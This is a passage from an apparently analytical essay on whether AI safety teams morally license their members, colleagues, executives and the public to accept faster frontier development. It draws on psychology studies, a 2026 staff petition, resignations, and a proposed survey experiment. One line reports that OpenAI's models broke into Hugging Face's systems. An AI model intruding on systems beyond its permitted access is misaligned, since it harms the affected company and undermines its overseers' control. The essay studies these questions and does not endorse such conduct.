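| 2 | 66 white men | Management training on women's success, or on employees' success | Less support for a lawsuit by women whom the company had passed over (0.49) |
| 3 | 39 white male students | Diversity statement and training, or a mission statement and general training | Less belief that the company discriminated, although women earned 81% of men's pay (0.92) |
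| 4 | 61 white men | A news report on a real lawsuit, with or without a sentence about an award for being a good employer of mothers | The women's case seemed weaker (0.75) |
| 5 | 150 white adults | Diversity statement, or mission statement | A Black employee's complaint seemed weaker (0.39) and he seemed less likable (0.39) |
| 6 | 53 white adults who had managed employees | People listed what their own employer did for diversity, or for the environment | A discrimination complaint seemed less valid (0.79) and less serious (0.57) |

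In the third experiment, the men who had read about diversity training remembered the pay gap correctly but were less inclined to call it discrimination. In the fifth experiment, people also tended to see the man who complained as more of a complainer, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Most of the experiments were small, and several results barely reached significance or just missed it. In the second experiment, which had 33 people per group, the effect on support for the lawsuit was 0.49 standard deviations, about the smallest that would be significant with groups of that size. In the fourth, Kaiser and colleagues excluded six participants who had misremembered what they read. With those participants included, the group that had read about the award still rated the case as weaker, but the difference in how fair the company seemed was no longer significant.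 All the experiments measured opinions, and none tested whether anyone rejected a real complaint.

*It's fair for us*, by Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, reports three further experiments with women. Women also thought a company treated them more fairly, and were less supportive of a lawsuit against it, when it offered diversity training, even though its hiring decisions had put women at a disadvantage. This extends the result to the people the program was meant to protect. However, the two teams overlap, so a retest by independent researchers would be better evidence.

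Kaiser and colleagues did not explain their results by licensing. They argued that a diversity program makes a company's procedures look fair, so a complaint against the company looks unreasonable. This resembles moral credentials, except that the credentials belong to the company and people use them to excuse it rather than themselves. The sixth experiment supports the distinction. Its control group listed what their employer did for the environment, which is also a good deed. If any good deed by an employer made people more tolerant, this group should also have dismissed the discrimination complaint. Only the group that had thought about diversity did so, perhaps because a diversity program, unlike recycling, seems to be evidence about discrimination.

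A person who knows only that a company has a diversity program could reasonably give it some credit, since companies with such programs may on average treat minorities better than companies without them. This becomes an error when the person keeps giving that credit after seeing figures that contradict it, or when the program has no effect. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study of more than 700 organizations over 30 years, which found that most diversity structures made no difference to how many Black managers an organization later had.

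A smaller experiment in *Moral Policies* (2015), with 115 participants, suggests that an employer's policy affects what people say more easily than what they do. An employer's moral policy licensed people to express prejudice, but only when the situation gave them an innocent explanation. The policy had no effect on whether they chose a white candidate or an equally qualified Black one.

### Companies and leaders with a good record

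Executives may also treat a company's good record as a licence to do harm. *License to Ill* (2013), by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, used data from 1996 to 2002 on 49 Fortune 500 companies and found that companies that did more good went on to do more harm to employees, customers or the public. Nealon, in a summary for the University of California, puts the ratio at about one harmful action for every five good ones. The pattern was stronger at companies whose chief executive took care to appear moral.

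The study had no neutral control, because nobody can randomly assign companies to do good works. Ormiston and Wong adjusted for firm size, which could otherwise explain the result because large companies do more of everything. It is harder to rule out that a company expecting trouble might do good works in advance, as participants in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* did when they expected to turn down a Black candidate. The expectation of harm would then have led to the good works. The sample of 49 was also small and included only companies whose chief executives had a reasonable amount of press coverage, so the pattern may not apply to less prominent companies. There is no known direct retest.

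Nealon illustrates the finding with the oil company BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, said BP's safety record was among the best in the industry, and the company was training its employees in safety. In 2010 managers missed warning signs on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded and killed 11 people. This example is closer to the AI case than a charitable donation is, because it involves safety work and a safety disaster. But a single case picked out after the disaster cannot show that the training made anyone careless. Other oil companies also train their staff and have had no such explosion.

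Ahmad, Klotz and Bolino (2021) looked at good deeds by a leader's staff rather than by the company. In *Can Good Followers Create Unethical Leaders?*, they proposed that when staff go beyond what their jobs require, their leader gains a moral licence and behaves less ethically. An article presenting this research to managers in MIT Sloan Management Review says that leaders who take credit for their teams' good deeds sometimes feel entitled to act unethically. This is the closest parallel in the workplace research to a safety team whose work licenses the executives above it. Young, who summarized the research for the British Psychological Society, cautions that much more work is needed on whether leaders really use this credit for bad deeds at work, and over how long.

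### The safety team as cover

Besides its own members, a safety team could license executives, staff who build more capable models, and outsiders who judge the company. These are inferences, since nobody has tested them at an AI company.

An engineer who trains models might hear about the April start and think that colleagues are taking care of the danger. That can be a sensible division of labor, just as pilots leave engine inspections to mechanics. It starts to look like licensing when the engineer does not know or care whether the safety team has what it needs. In the April case, the tests for the new model do not exist, and an engineer who is reassured just because the team exists will not find that out. If Kouchaki's experiments apply, the effect would be strongest among engineers who think of the safety team as part of their own group and absent among those who see it as an obstacle.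 Bringing the safety team closer to the rest of the company has obvious advantages, but it might also make it easier for engineers to use the team's work as an excuse.

Executives can take credit for a team they hired and pay for. An executive who approved a larger safety budget in February might feel easier about approving the April start. Ormiston and Wong's result suggests that this is most likely among executives who most want to appear moral, although wanting to appear responsible about AI might also make an executive afraid of a public failure.

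Regulators, journalists, customers and job applicants mostly can't inspect a company's models, so the existence of a safety team is one of the few things they can observe. In the promotions experiment, when people had the promotion figures, the figures mattered far more than the diversity statement. Ratings of the company's fairness differed by 1.37 points between equal and unequal promotion rates, compared with 0.30 between the two statements. When Kaiser and colleagues looked at the three groups separately, the diversity statement made a statistically significant difference only among people who had no figures. The groups were too small to show that it mattered less to the others. But if it did, this kind of cover would work best where outsiders know least, and outsiders know little about frontier AI companies.

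Experts may also be misled by diversity structures. Kaiser and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,000 American civil rights decisions over 35 years, which found that judges increasingly treated the presence of these structures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, without asking whether the structures protected anyone. A regulator would make the same mistake by accepting a published safety policy and a list of safety staff as proof that a company is careful.

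Some critics of AI companies, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, say that safety teams already provide this kind of cover. They argue that a respected safety team helps a frontier company get the talented staff, investors and tolerant governments it needs. On this view, safety researchers speed up AI development more by being there than they slow it down with their tests, whatever their private opinions. The team's silence also reassures others, since an engineer or a regulator can reasonably conclude that the April start is safe if the people who know most about the danger do not object to it.

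Critics also use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting something else as safety work. In a 2024 study of one form of it, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had mainly made its model more capable. Everyone there would then gain a moral licence from work that had not made the model less dangerous.

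Defenders of safety teams reply that a company without one would build the same models anyway and be less aware of the risks. Nobody there would have noticed that the tests for the new model were missing, so nobody would have objected in March. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even ten people who cared about the danger could put cheap safeguards in place at a company otherwise rushing ahead.

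Kaiser and colleagues' experiments on diversity programs are better evidence about a published safety policy than about a working safety team, which also helps the defenders. A diversity statement is quick to write and will never produce an embarrassing result, but a safety team can find that a model is dangerous and record it in a document that the company later has to explain.

Both sides can be right about the effects they describe, since a safety team could make a company better informed about danger and also more trusted than it deserves. The two sides then disagree about what the company would do without the team. If it would lose enough staff, money or political support to slow down, the undeserved trust matters a great deal. If competitors would push it to continue at the same speed, losing the team would mainly make it less careful. None of the workplace studies helps decide this,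 because they measure how people react to a good deed, not what an organization does when the good deed stops.

It is easier to find out whether a particular team does more than provide cover. A team that has delayed a release, changed how the company trains a model or stopped a project has influenced decisions. The critics' account becomes more plausible if a team has done none of these things, although it may have prevented bad plans before anyone outside heard of them.

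### How close do these studies come to a safety researcher's situation?

| Study | What is similar | What is different | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and Loewenstein | Skilled professionals with a conflict of interest in their own work | The reminder was of hardship, and the doctors judged small gifts | Moderate |
| Yam and colleagues | Real employees, whose managers rated how much they helped | The help was forced, and the misconduct was petty | Low |
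| Schwitzgebel and Rust | Thinking about morality is the whole job | Nobody measured what the professors accepted from their employers | Moderate |
| Kouchaki | The good deed belongs to a person's group | The tasks were imaginary hiring decisions | Low for safety staff, moderate for their colleagues |
| List and Momeni | Real pay, and an employer that does good | Workers on a short job cheated the employer | Low |
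| Kaiser and colleagues | People discount evidence against a company because it has a program for that problem | Participants did not run the program | Low for safety staff, high for outsiders |
| Ormiston and Wong | Executives at large companies, over several years | The study followed companies, not individual staff | Low for safety staff, moderate for executives |

The studies of doctors and ethics professors are the closest to the case of safety researchers who feel licensed by their own work, though neither group had to judge a decision by their employer. The study of doctors included a temptation and random assignment but no good deed. Ethics professors do have a moral job, but they weren't randomly assigned to it, and the research didn't tempt them. The doctors' result gives a modest reason to think that safety staff who feel they have given up a lot could become more accepting of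 their employer's decisions. There is also modest reason, from the professors' result, to doubt that a moral job changes conduct much in either direction.

The evidence is better for the people around the researcher. *Presumed Fair* covered four types of program, including ones that people listed from their own workplaces. It found that people take evidence of a problem less seriously when the company has a program to address it, and a company with a safety team is in much the same situation. A safety team is therefore more likely to make the rest of the company, or the public, stop asking questions than its own members. This is still a prediction from small experiments on discrimination, and a safety team that publishes unwelcome results could have the opposite effect.

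## What do safety staff at AI companies say and do?

If safety work makes people more willing to accept acceleration, safety staff should object to it less than colleagues who know the same facts but do other work. If moral credits are the reason, their objections should also decline with each year in the job, as they earn more credits. Moral credentials are less likely to produce such a decline, since in Effron's experiments weak evidence of virtue worked as well as strong evidence.

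Nobody seems to have published a test of these predictions. The only evidence is a public record, mostly from 2026, of letters, resignations, interviews and anonymous remarks. It has no proper comparison group, so licensing could be affecting even safety researchers who say they are worried. The record also mixes worry about the technology, objection to a particular decision, and action that involves personal sacrifice. Worry is stronger evidence against moral credentials than against moral credits, since people who use up credits still see the decision as wrong.

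### The July letter

The largest public statement by staff is "Pacing the Frontier", the petition of July 28, 2026 that Leo Gao signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text. The signers warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2.

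On the first evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi gives the results:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the staff count seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signers work elsewhere in Google. All three staff counts include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed is presumably higher.

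Anthropic's staff signed about three times as often as OpenAI's. If an employer's good reputation licensed its staff, people at Anthropic, the company best known for safety, should object least. The difference is only weak evidence against vicarious licensing, because Anthropic attracts people who were already worried about AI.

The list cannot show whether safety staff signed more or less often than others. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list as it stood at the end of the first day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, and many others gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which at Anthropic and OpenAI can mean almost any technical job. Several heads of safety teams signed, but so did Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is clearly capabilities work, since it is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires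 most of its general abilities.

The 70 comments that signers left allow a rough comparison between safety staff and people in other jobs. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks" every few months and would eventually meet problems that need more time. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. Some people in other jobs were at least as alarmed. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that it was "an insane and suicidal thing to do" for the industry to try to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Joseph was milder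 and thought it prudent to have the option of slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

These comments show no obvious gap between safety staff and the other commenters. However, the commenters chose both to sign and to comment, and only a handful gave a job title that mentions safety, alignment or risk. If licensing had made some safety researchers less inclined to object, they would be among the thousands who did not sign.

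Signing the petition was also a weak form of objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers asked for the ability to slow down, not a pause, and disagreed about how useful it would be. Danny Sawyer of Google, for instance, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

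Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticized the wording as too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate, and that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The vagueness also makes a signature harder to interpret. The invented researcher could have signed sincerely and still said nothing about the April start. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed, which involved no promise to slow down, and on August 28 the company began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

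### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, who signed the petition as an Anthropic employee, resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes his posts announcing the resignation on September 8, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be part of the remedy.

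According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. That reputation may have made it easier for him to accept a job making models more capable, which would be an example of vicarious licensing. But a reputation for safety is also a sensible reason to choose an employer, and any comfort it gave him lasted only four months.

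According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the safety work at both Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not accuse Anthropic's safety researchers of pretending. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Unlike signing a statement, resigning cost him money. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

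Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

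Two people are too few to show whether licensing or one of several other explanations accounts for who stays. Their choices fit licensing, because Coxon, a capabilities researcher, left and Hubinger, who has a long record of safety work, stayed. But nearly all of Anthropic's capabilities researchers stayed too, though they have no such record. If people without a safety record found it harder to accept the race, many more of them should have left. Hubinger may also think he can reduce the danger by staying, which Coxon had less reason to think about pretraining.

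Hubinger's words are better evidence than the fact that he has stayed. Someone reassured by his own safety record would be unlikely to announce a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the lack of a plan, so his reply is evidence against moral credentials, though not against moral credits. Mills reports that he also wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by his own chief executive, so he was not contradicting his employer.

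Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, also responded. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is only weak evidence that a longer record of safety work does not reduce worry. Senior staff include heads of product and pretraining, who may have done little safety work, and senior staff may be more concerned because they see unreleased models earlier. Marks was also giving his impression rather than a count, and employees who are concerned may still not object.

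Coxon and Marks both explained why people who worry about AI keep building it. Marks named commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help to justify pushing ahead. Neither suggested that pride in safety work plays a part. This is weak evidence against licensing, since the people Engel and Szech paid to predict the results of their experiment also failed to predict licensing. Coxon's account of Anthropic also matches Zarkesh's, in which people accept the race because they trust their own company more than its rivals.

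On September 13, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed. A day earlier he had published an essay on pacing AI development, saying that pacing did not mean halting training. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his remedy, and that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Whether or not that criticism is fair, anyone at Anthropic could by then say that AI might kill everyone without departing from what Amodei had said. Such statements therefore reveal less about a person's willingness to object than they would have a few years earlier.

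### Who resigns, and who gets noticed

Until Coxon, the resignations that drew the most attention came from safety researchers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, when Axios (2026) reported a wave of warnings from company insiders, some of whom quit in protest. If a safety record made it easier to go along with a company's plans, we would expect safety researchers to be the least likely to resign over them.

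Nobody knows how many people in each kind of job have left for such reasons, which weakens this argument. Journalists have more reason to report that a safety researcher has quit in protest than that a data engineer has. An engineer who leaves over the same worry may tell only a few friends. By paddo's figures, Sharma's announcement reached about 1 million people, Leike's 6 million and Coxon's 169 million within five days. paddo credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who confirmed what he said while still employed at the company. Whatever the reason, publicity is a poor guide to how often people resign.

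People who resign also differ from those who stay. They may have savings, few dependents, another job in view or an unusually strong dislike of compromise. If the safety researchers who object most strongly resign, the remaining team will object less on average even though no individual has changed. An outsider comparing the team's statements over several years could easily mistake this for licensing.

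Leike rejected one frontier company's priorities and went on to do safety work at another, Anthropic. He may have thought Anthropic was better run, but his move doesn't show whether his safety record made the wider AI race easier to accept.

### What staff say in private

Most staff neither sign nor resign, so anonymous reports are a useful supplement. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

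Mills gave the fullest account on November 24, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. They also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

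The more worrying of the two outcomes was that staff had all stopped questioning, and this is good evidence that they have not. Those who argue about whether training should continue at all are questioning their company's largest decision. But Mills does not say how many of the sources, or of those who want to stop training, work on safety. If most of those who want to stop are engineers, and most of those who think the problem is fixable are safety researchers, the report would fit licensing very well, though it would also fit safety researchers knowing more about fixes.

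Someone relying on moral credits might talk to a reporter without objecting at work. The sources also may not be typical of safety staff, since contented staff have less reason to call a journalist.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to a recent model's pretraining. Staff objections may have contributed to these changes, but the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere may have too, and Mills does not trace the decisions to anyone's argument.

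A survey could reach people who don't sign public statements or talk to reporters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Not all of them worked at companies, so the survey reflects the wider field and cannot show whether working on safety at a company affects people's views. A search in December 2026 found no survey that compared safety staff with their colleagues.

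*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would start by surveying staff at frontier companies on whether they would sign a conditional pledge. If enough people at every company signed, all signers would stop advancing AI models for some months, so nobody would have to fear stopping alone. They could still do any other work during that time. A safety researcher could therefore keep the pledge without changing what they do, while a capabilities engineer would have to stop doing their job, so a high rate of agreement among safety staff would be weak evidence of what they would give up.

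### When a company loosens its own rules

Reactions to a specific decision, such as Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026, would be more informative than general worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) linked the wider loosening of safety commitments to competition, which can push executives into decisions they would otherwise avoid.

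Khlaaf is an outsider, and the December search found no public reaction from Anthropic's own safety staff, for or against the change. Some of them may have argued against the new policy internally, and some may have helped write it because they thought the old one was unworkable. Their public silence is compatible with moral licensing, but employees seldom criticize their company's policies in public, whatever their jobs.

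A looser written commitment could also strengthen the effect of moral credentials, if that effect does depend on ambiguity. A safety researcher who would have objected to a broken promise in 2025 might find nothing definite to object to in 2026.

OpenAI made a comparable change in the same month. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that it dissolved its mission alignment team, which it had set up to make sure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, signed the July petition as an OpenAI employee and commented that he hoped any new governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His endorsement was more cautious than those of several engineers. That could be a sign of licensing, or Achiam may always have distrusted heavy regulation. The public record doesn't show what he would have written without his years of safety work.

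### Speak in public, or argue inside?

Public silence is hard to interpret partly because some safety researchers keep quiet on purpose. Before the July letter, a critic who had written a book calling for a global ban debated this online with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

The critic wanted safety researchers to say publicly that the race is reckless and that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own company. According to the critic, elected officials had noticed that company staff do not say this, and some concluded that the danger could not be so serious. Even a dozen respected people at one company could make the view easier for others to voice by saying this publicly. The critic did not expect researchers to campaign, and thought it would be enough to mention briefly on a podcast, before discussing technical work, that stopping would be better. Without such reminders,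 a cheerful conversation about alignment gives listeners the impression that scientists have things under control.

The critic, like those who see safety teams as cover, thought that alignment researchers' silent approval helps keep the race going. On this view, researchers who can keep their jobs only by never saying what they think should quit and say publicly that this is why.

The DeepMind researcher replied that a few more voices would change little, since famous scientists were already saying such things and company heads were not. Most safety researchers have no public profile, and their capabilities colleagues do not follow what they say in interviews. A widely read internal memo, or frank comments in a busy internal channel, would reach those colleagues directly and with less risk. Public controversy could lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers, which the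 researcher thought had already happened to some extent. Managers would then listen to them less when choosing safer training methods or making a high-stakes decision. The researcher expected that one remark would lose them permission to speak to the media, but not their job. They admitted that listeners to a recent podcast might have drawn wrong conclusions about their views, and regarded this as a real drawback but one worth accepting.

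A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind sided with the critic. At OpenAI they had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when they hardly cared whether they kept the job. In hindsight, they often could not name anything they had good reason to fear. They had come to think that most people at such companies watch what others are willing to say, so staff who try to exert influence quietly can strengthen the taboo on speaking out, which they mean to weaken. If this is right, much of the silence at AI companies comes from habitual caution rather than moral licensing.

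Events in 2026 are relevant to the disagreement but don't settle it. The DeepMind researcher had said they would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly called for everyone to stop. More than 1,200 signed the July petition, but it asked for something much weaker, so the prediction remains untested. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly and kept their jobs, which suggests that the risk of dismissal is small, at least at Anthropic and for statements close to the chief executive's own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of them lost influence over decisions by speaking out.

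Coxon's posts got far more public attention once current employees had confirmed them, which supports the critic. It is less clear that attention changes what companies do. paddo notes that Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI before the posts appeared.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone is arguing inside these companies. When people say they can change things from the inside, Antonin answers, "then show me what you changed". That standard is hard to meet, because companies keep their internal arguments confidential and a good argument can lose. An easier standard would be whether the researcher has made the argument at all. Someone who has written a memo about missing tests can at least remember who received it and how they replied.

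## How could licensing be told apart from sincere judgement and other biases?

A safety researcher who never wrote a memo about the missing tests may have been influenced by moral licensing. Several other things could also explain the silence, and one of them involves no bias.

### The rival explanations

The most favorable explanation is that the employee has carefully judged that staying at the company, and choosing when to object, does more good than the alternatives. That judgement should change when the facts behind it change.

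Another possibility is selection, meaning the company hired people who already accepted its plans and the job changed nobody's mind. Selection can also bring in people who worry more than most, since Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. Worried people who take such a job presumably already think that building the models carefully is a reasonable response to the danger.

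Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they do. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, argued that people often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief, because their behavior is harder to change. A researcher who thinks the AI race is wrong but whose work helps a company stay in it might gradually decide that the race is not so bad.

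In moral disengagement, Bandura's term for switching off one's own standards, people may give an act a bland name, compare it with something worse, play down the harm, or shift responsibility to their superiors or the group. The researcher might call the April start a schedule change, or reason that dates are for executives to decide. Such remarks don't prove disengagement, because some may be true; a competitor may really be more reckless, for instance.

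Pay and status can also bias people who never consciously think about them. In an online discussion of safety jobs at frontier companies, one commenter thought money and status were the main reasons to take one. When Anthropic filed to go public, *Anthropic files for IPO* in Tom's Hardware noted that a listing could let employees sell shares they had earned. Until they sell, an early start that helps the company also helps them.

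Finally, people tend to adopt the views of colleagues they like and respect, and to avoid quarrelling with them. Another commenter in the same discussion was certain that this would shift a safety researcher's beliefs, but expected the researcher to shift the company's beliefs a little too.

These explanations can be true together. An engineer's shares might create the wish for an early start, and a record of safety work might then make it easier to act on that wish. Evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't rule out licensing, but each of them leads to at least one expectation that licensing does not share:

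| Explanation | Observation that would support it | What to expect from licensing instead |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement | The same person objects when the tests are missing and accepts the plan when they are ready | Given the same facts, people object less after thinking about their own safety work |
| Selection | New staff accept acceleration as readily before their first day as they do two years later | Acceptance rises after people have done some safety work |
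| Cognitive dissonance | Acceptance is highest among people who feel they have helped to cause harm | Acceptance is highest among people who feel they have done good |
| Moral disengagement | Acceptance drops when people have to make and sign the decision themselves, whatever their record | People with a safety record accept more than others who have the same responsibility |
| Pay and status | Acceptance rises with the value of a person's unsold shares and drops after a sale | Among people with equal shares, those with a safety record accept more |
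| Ties to colleagues | After a transfer, a person's views move towards those of the new team | The licence comes from the person's own record, which a transfer does not erase |

None of these observations would be decisive alone. For example, someone who has worked hard on safety may feel both that the work did good and that it helped the company sell a dangerous product. A survey would have to ask about each feeling separately to distinguish dissonance from licensing.

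### A test in steps

An experimenter can address most of the rival explanations at once by randomly choosing which employees think about their safety work. The two groups will then have similar pay, friendships, knowledge and reasons for joining, so a reliable difference between their answers has to come from what they were thinking about.

1. A university team recruits safety staff from several companies and publishes its predictions and planned analysis in advance. It describes the survey as being about working life, much as Sah and Loewenstein did with their doctors.
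2. A computer randomly picks half of the participants to spend five minutes describing the safety work they are proudest of. The others describe something with no moral content, such as how they organize their week.
3. The computer also decides at random who will see the answers. Half of each group answer anonymously, and the other half know that colleagues will see their answers with their names attached. This step is there because Rotella and colleagues found licensing mainly among people who knew that others were watching.
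4. Everyone reads the same page about an invented company that brings forward the training of a stronger model by six months, before the tests for it exist. They rate from 0 to 10 how wrong the decision is and how strongly they would object.
5. Everyone then marks which of ten documents they would want to read before replying. The list includes the test plan, the security review and an outside critic's assessment. This measures whether people are still asking questions.

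Licensing would be supported if people who had described their safety work objected less than the neutral group. Moral credits would be the more likely mechanism if they still thought the decision as wrong as the neutral group did, and moral credentials if they thought it less wrong. If the gap appeared only among people whose colleagues could see their answers, that would support the reputation account.

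If the people who had described their safety work objected more than the other group, that would be moral consistency and would count against licensing. A gap near zero would also count against it if the test was large enough to rule out a small effect. If both groups wanted to read the same documents, that would give no sign that thinking about safety work stops people from asking questions, even if it made their objections milder.

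Describing their own safety work might also remind researchers of relevant facts. A researcher who remembers building forty good tests has some reason to think that testing can keep up with stronger models, and objecting less for that reason would be sincere judgement rather than licensing. The experimenters could check this by asking another group to describe a colleague's safety work. This group would recall similar facts without any personal credit, although they might feel somewhat licensed by the colleague's work.

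Another group could describe a time when their work made a model more capable. If they feel dissonance, they should find the early start more acceptable, because that would justify what they did. If they feel guilty and want to make up for it, they should object more. Guilt is more likely, judging by what Ferguson and colleagues found about people who had done something bad.

The design's weakest point is that it varies whether people are reminded of their safety work, not whether they do it. People in the neutral group also know they do safety work, and years of it may have licensed them already. In that case, a null result would show only that recalling the work for five minutes has no additional effect.

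A company that wanted its engineers to spend a month on safety testing could run a stronger test. It could randomly choose half of them to go first, then survey everyone at the end of that month, before the other half started. Frontier companies have thousands of technical staff, so finding enough participants would be easier than in a study of safety teams. But the month would also teach the engineers about the danger, which could make them object more. To separate this effect from licensing, the company would need a third group that received the same briefings but did none of the work.

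### How many people would the test take?

If the true effect is *d* = 0.15, as in Many Labs 3, the usual rule of 16 / *d*² people per group means the study needs about 1,420 people in total, even without comparing the anonymous and named answers.

Frontier companies probably have relatively few safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a figure of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

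This is a columnist's tally with no published method, and it is unclear which jobs it includes. The LinkedIn figures that Trask used in July add up to about 26,000 people at three of the four companies, so either the companies have grown or the tally left out many employees. If 3.4% of those people worked on safety, that would be about 890 people, which is still too few. An online estimate from 2025 put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600 worldwide, including those at universities and nonprofits.

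The experimenters could manage with far fewer people by testing each person twice, once after describing safety work and once after describing something neutral. This helps in two ways. Each person provides an answer for both conditions, which halves the number needed. Each person is also compared with themselves, so it no longer matters that some people object to everything and others to almost nothing. How much this second advantage helps depends on the correlation *r* between a person's two answers, which is 0 if the first answer is no guide to the second and 1 if it predicts the second perfectly. The number of people needed is

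*N* = 16 × (1 − *r*) / *d*².

With *r* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.15, the required sample is 16 × 0.3 / 0.0225, or about 210 people. If their average difference was zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.10, so the test could rule out an effect of 0.15.

The table gives the requirements for several designs, all with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15:

| Design | People needed |
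|---|---|
| Two separate groups, each tested once | 1,420 |
| Two separate groups, after everyone has rated a similar decision some weeks before (*r* = 0.7) | 725 |
| Everyone tested under both conditions (*r* = 0.7) | 210 |
| Everyone tested under both conditions (*r* = 0.5) | 350 |
| Everyone tested under both conditions, to show that licensing occurs only when colleagues see the answers (*r* = 0.7) | 840 |

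The sample size in the last row looks impractical, but about 75 people would be enough if being watched has an effect as large as the 0.51 that Rotella and colleagues estimated. A small experiment could therefore test for an effect of that size, but not a smaller one.

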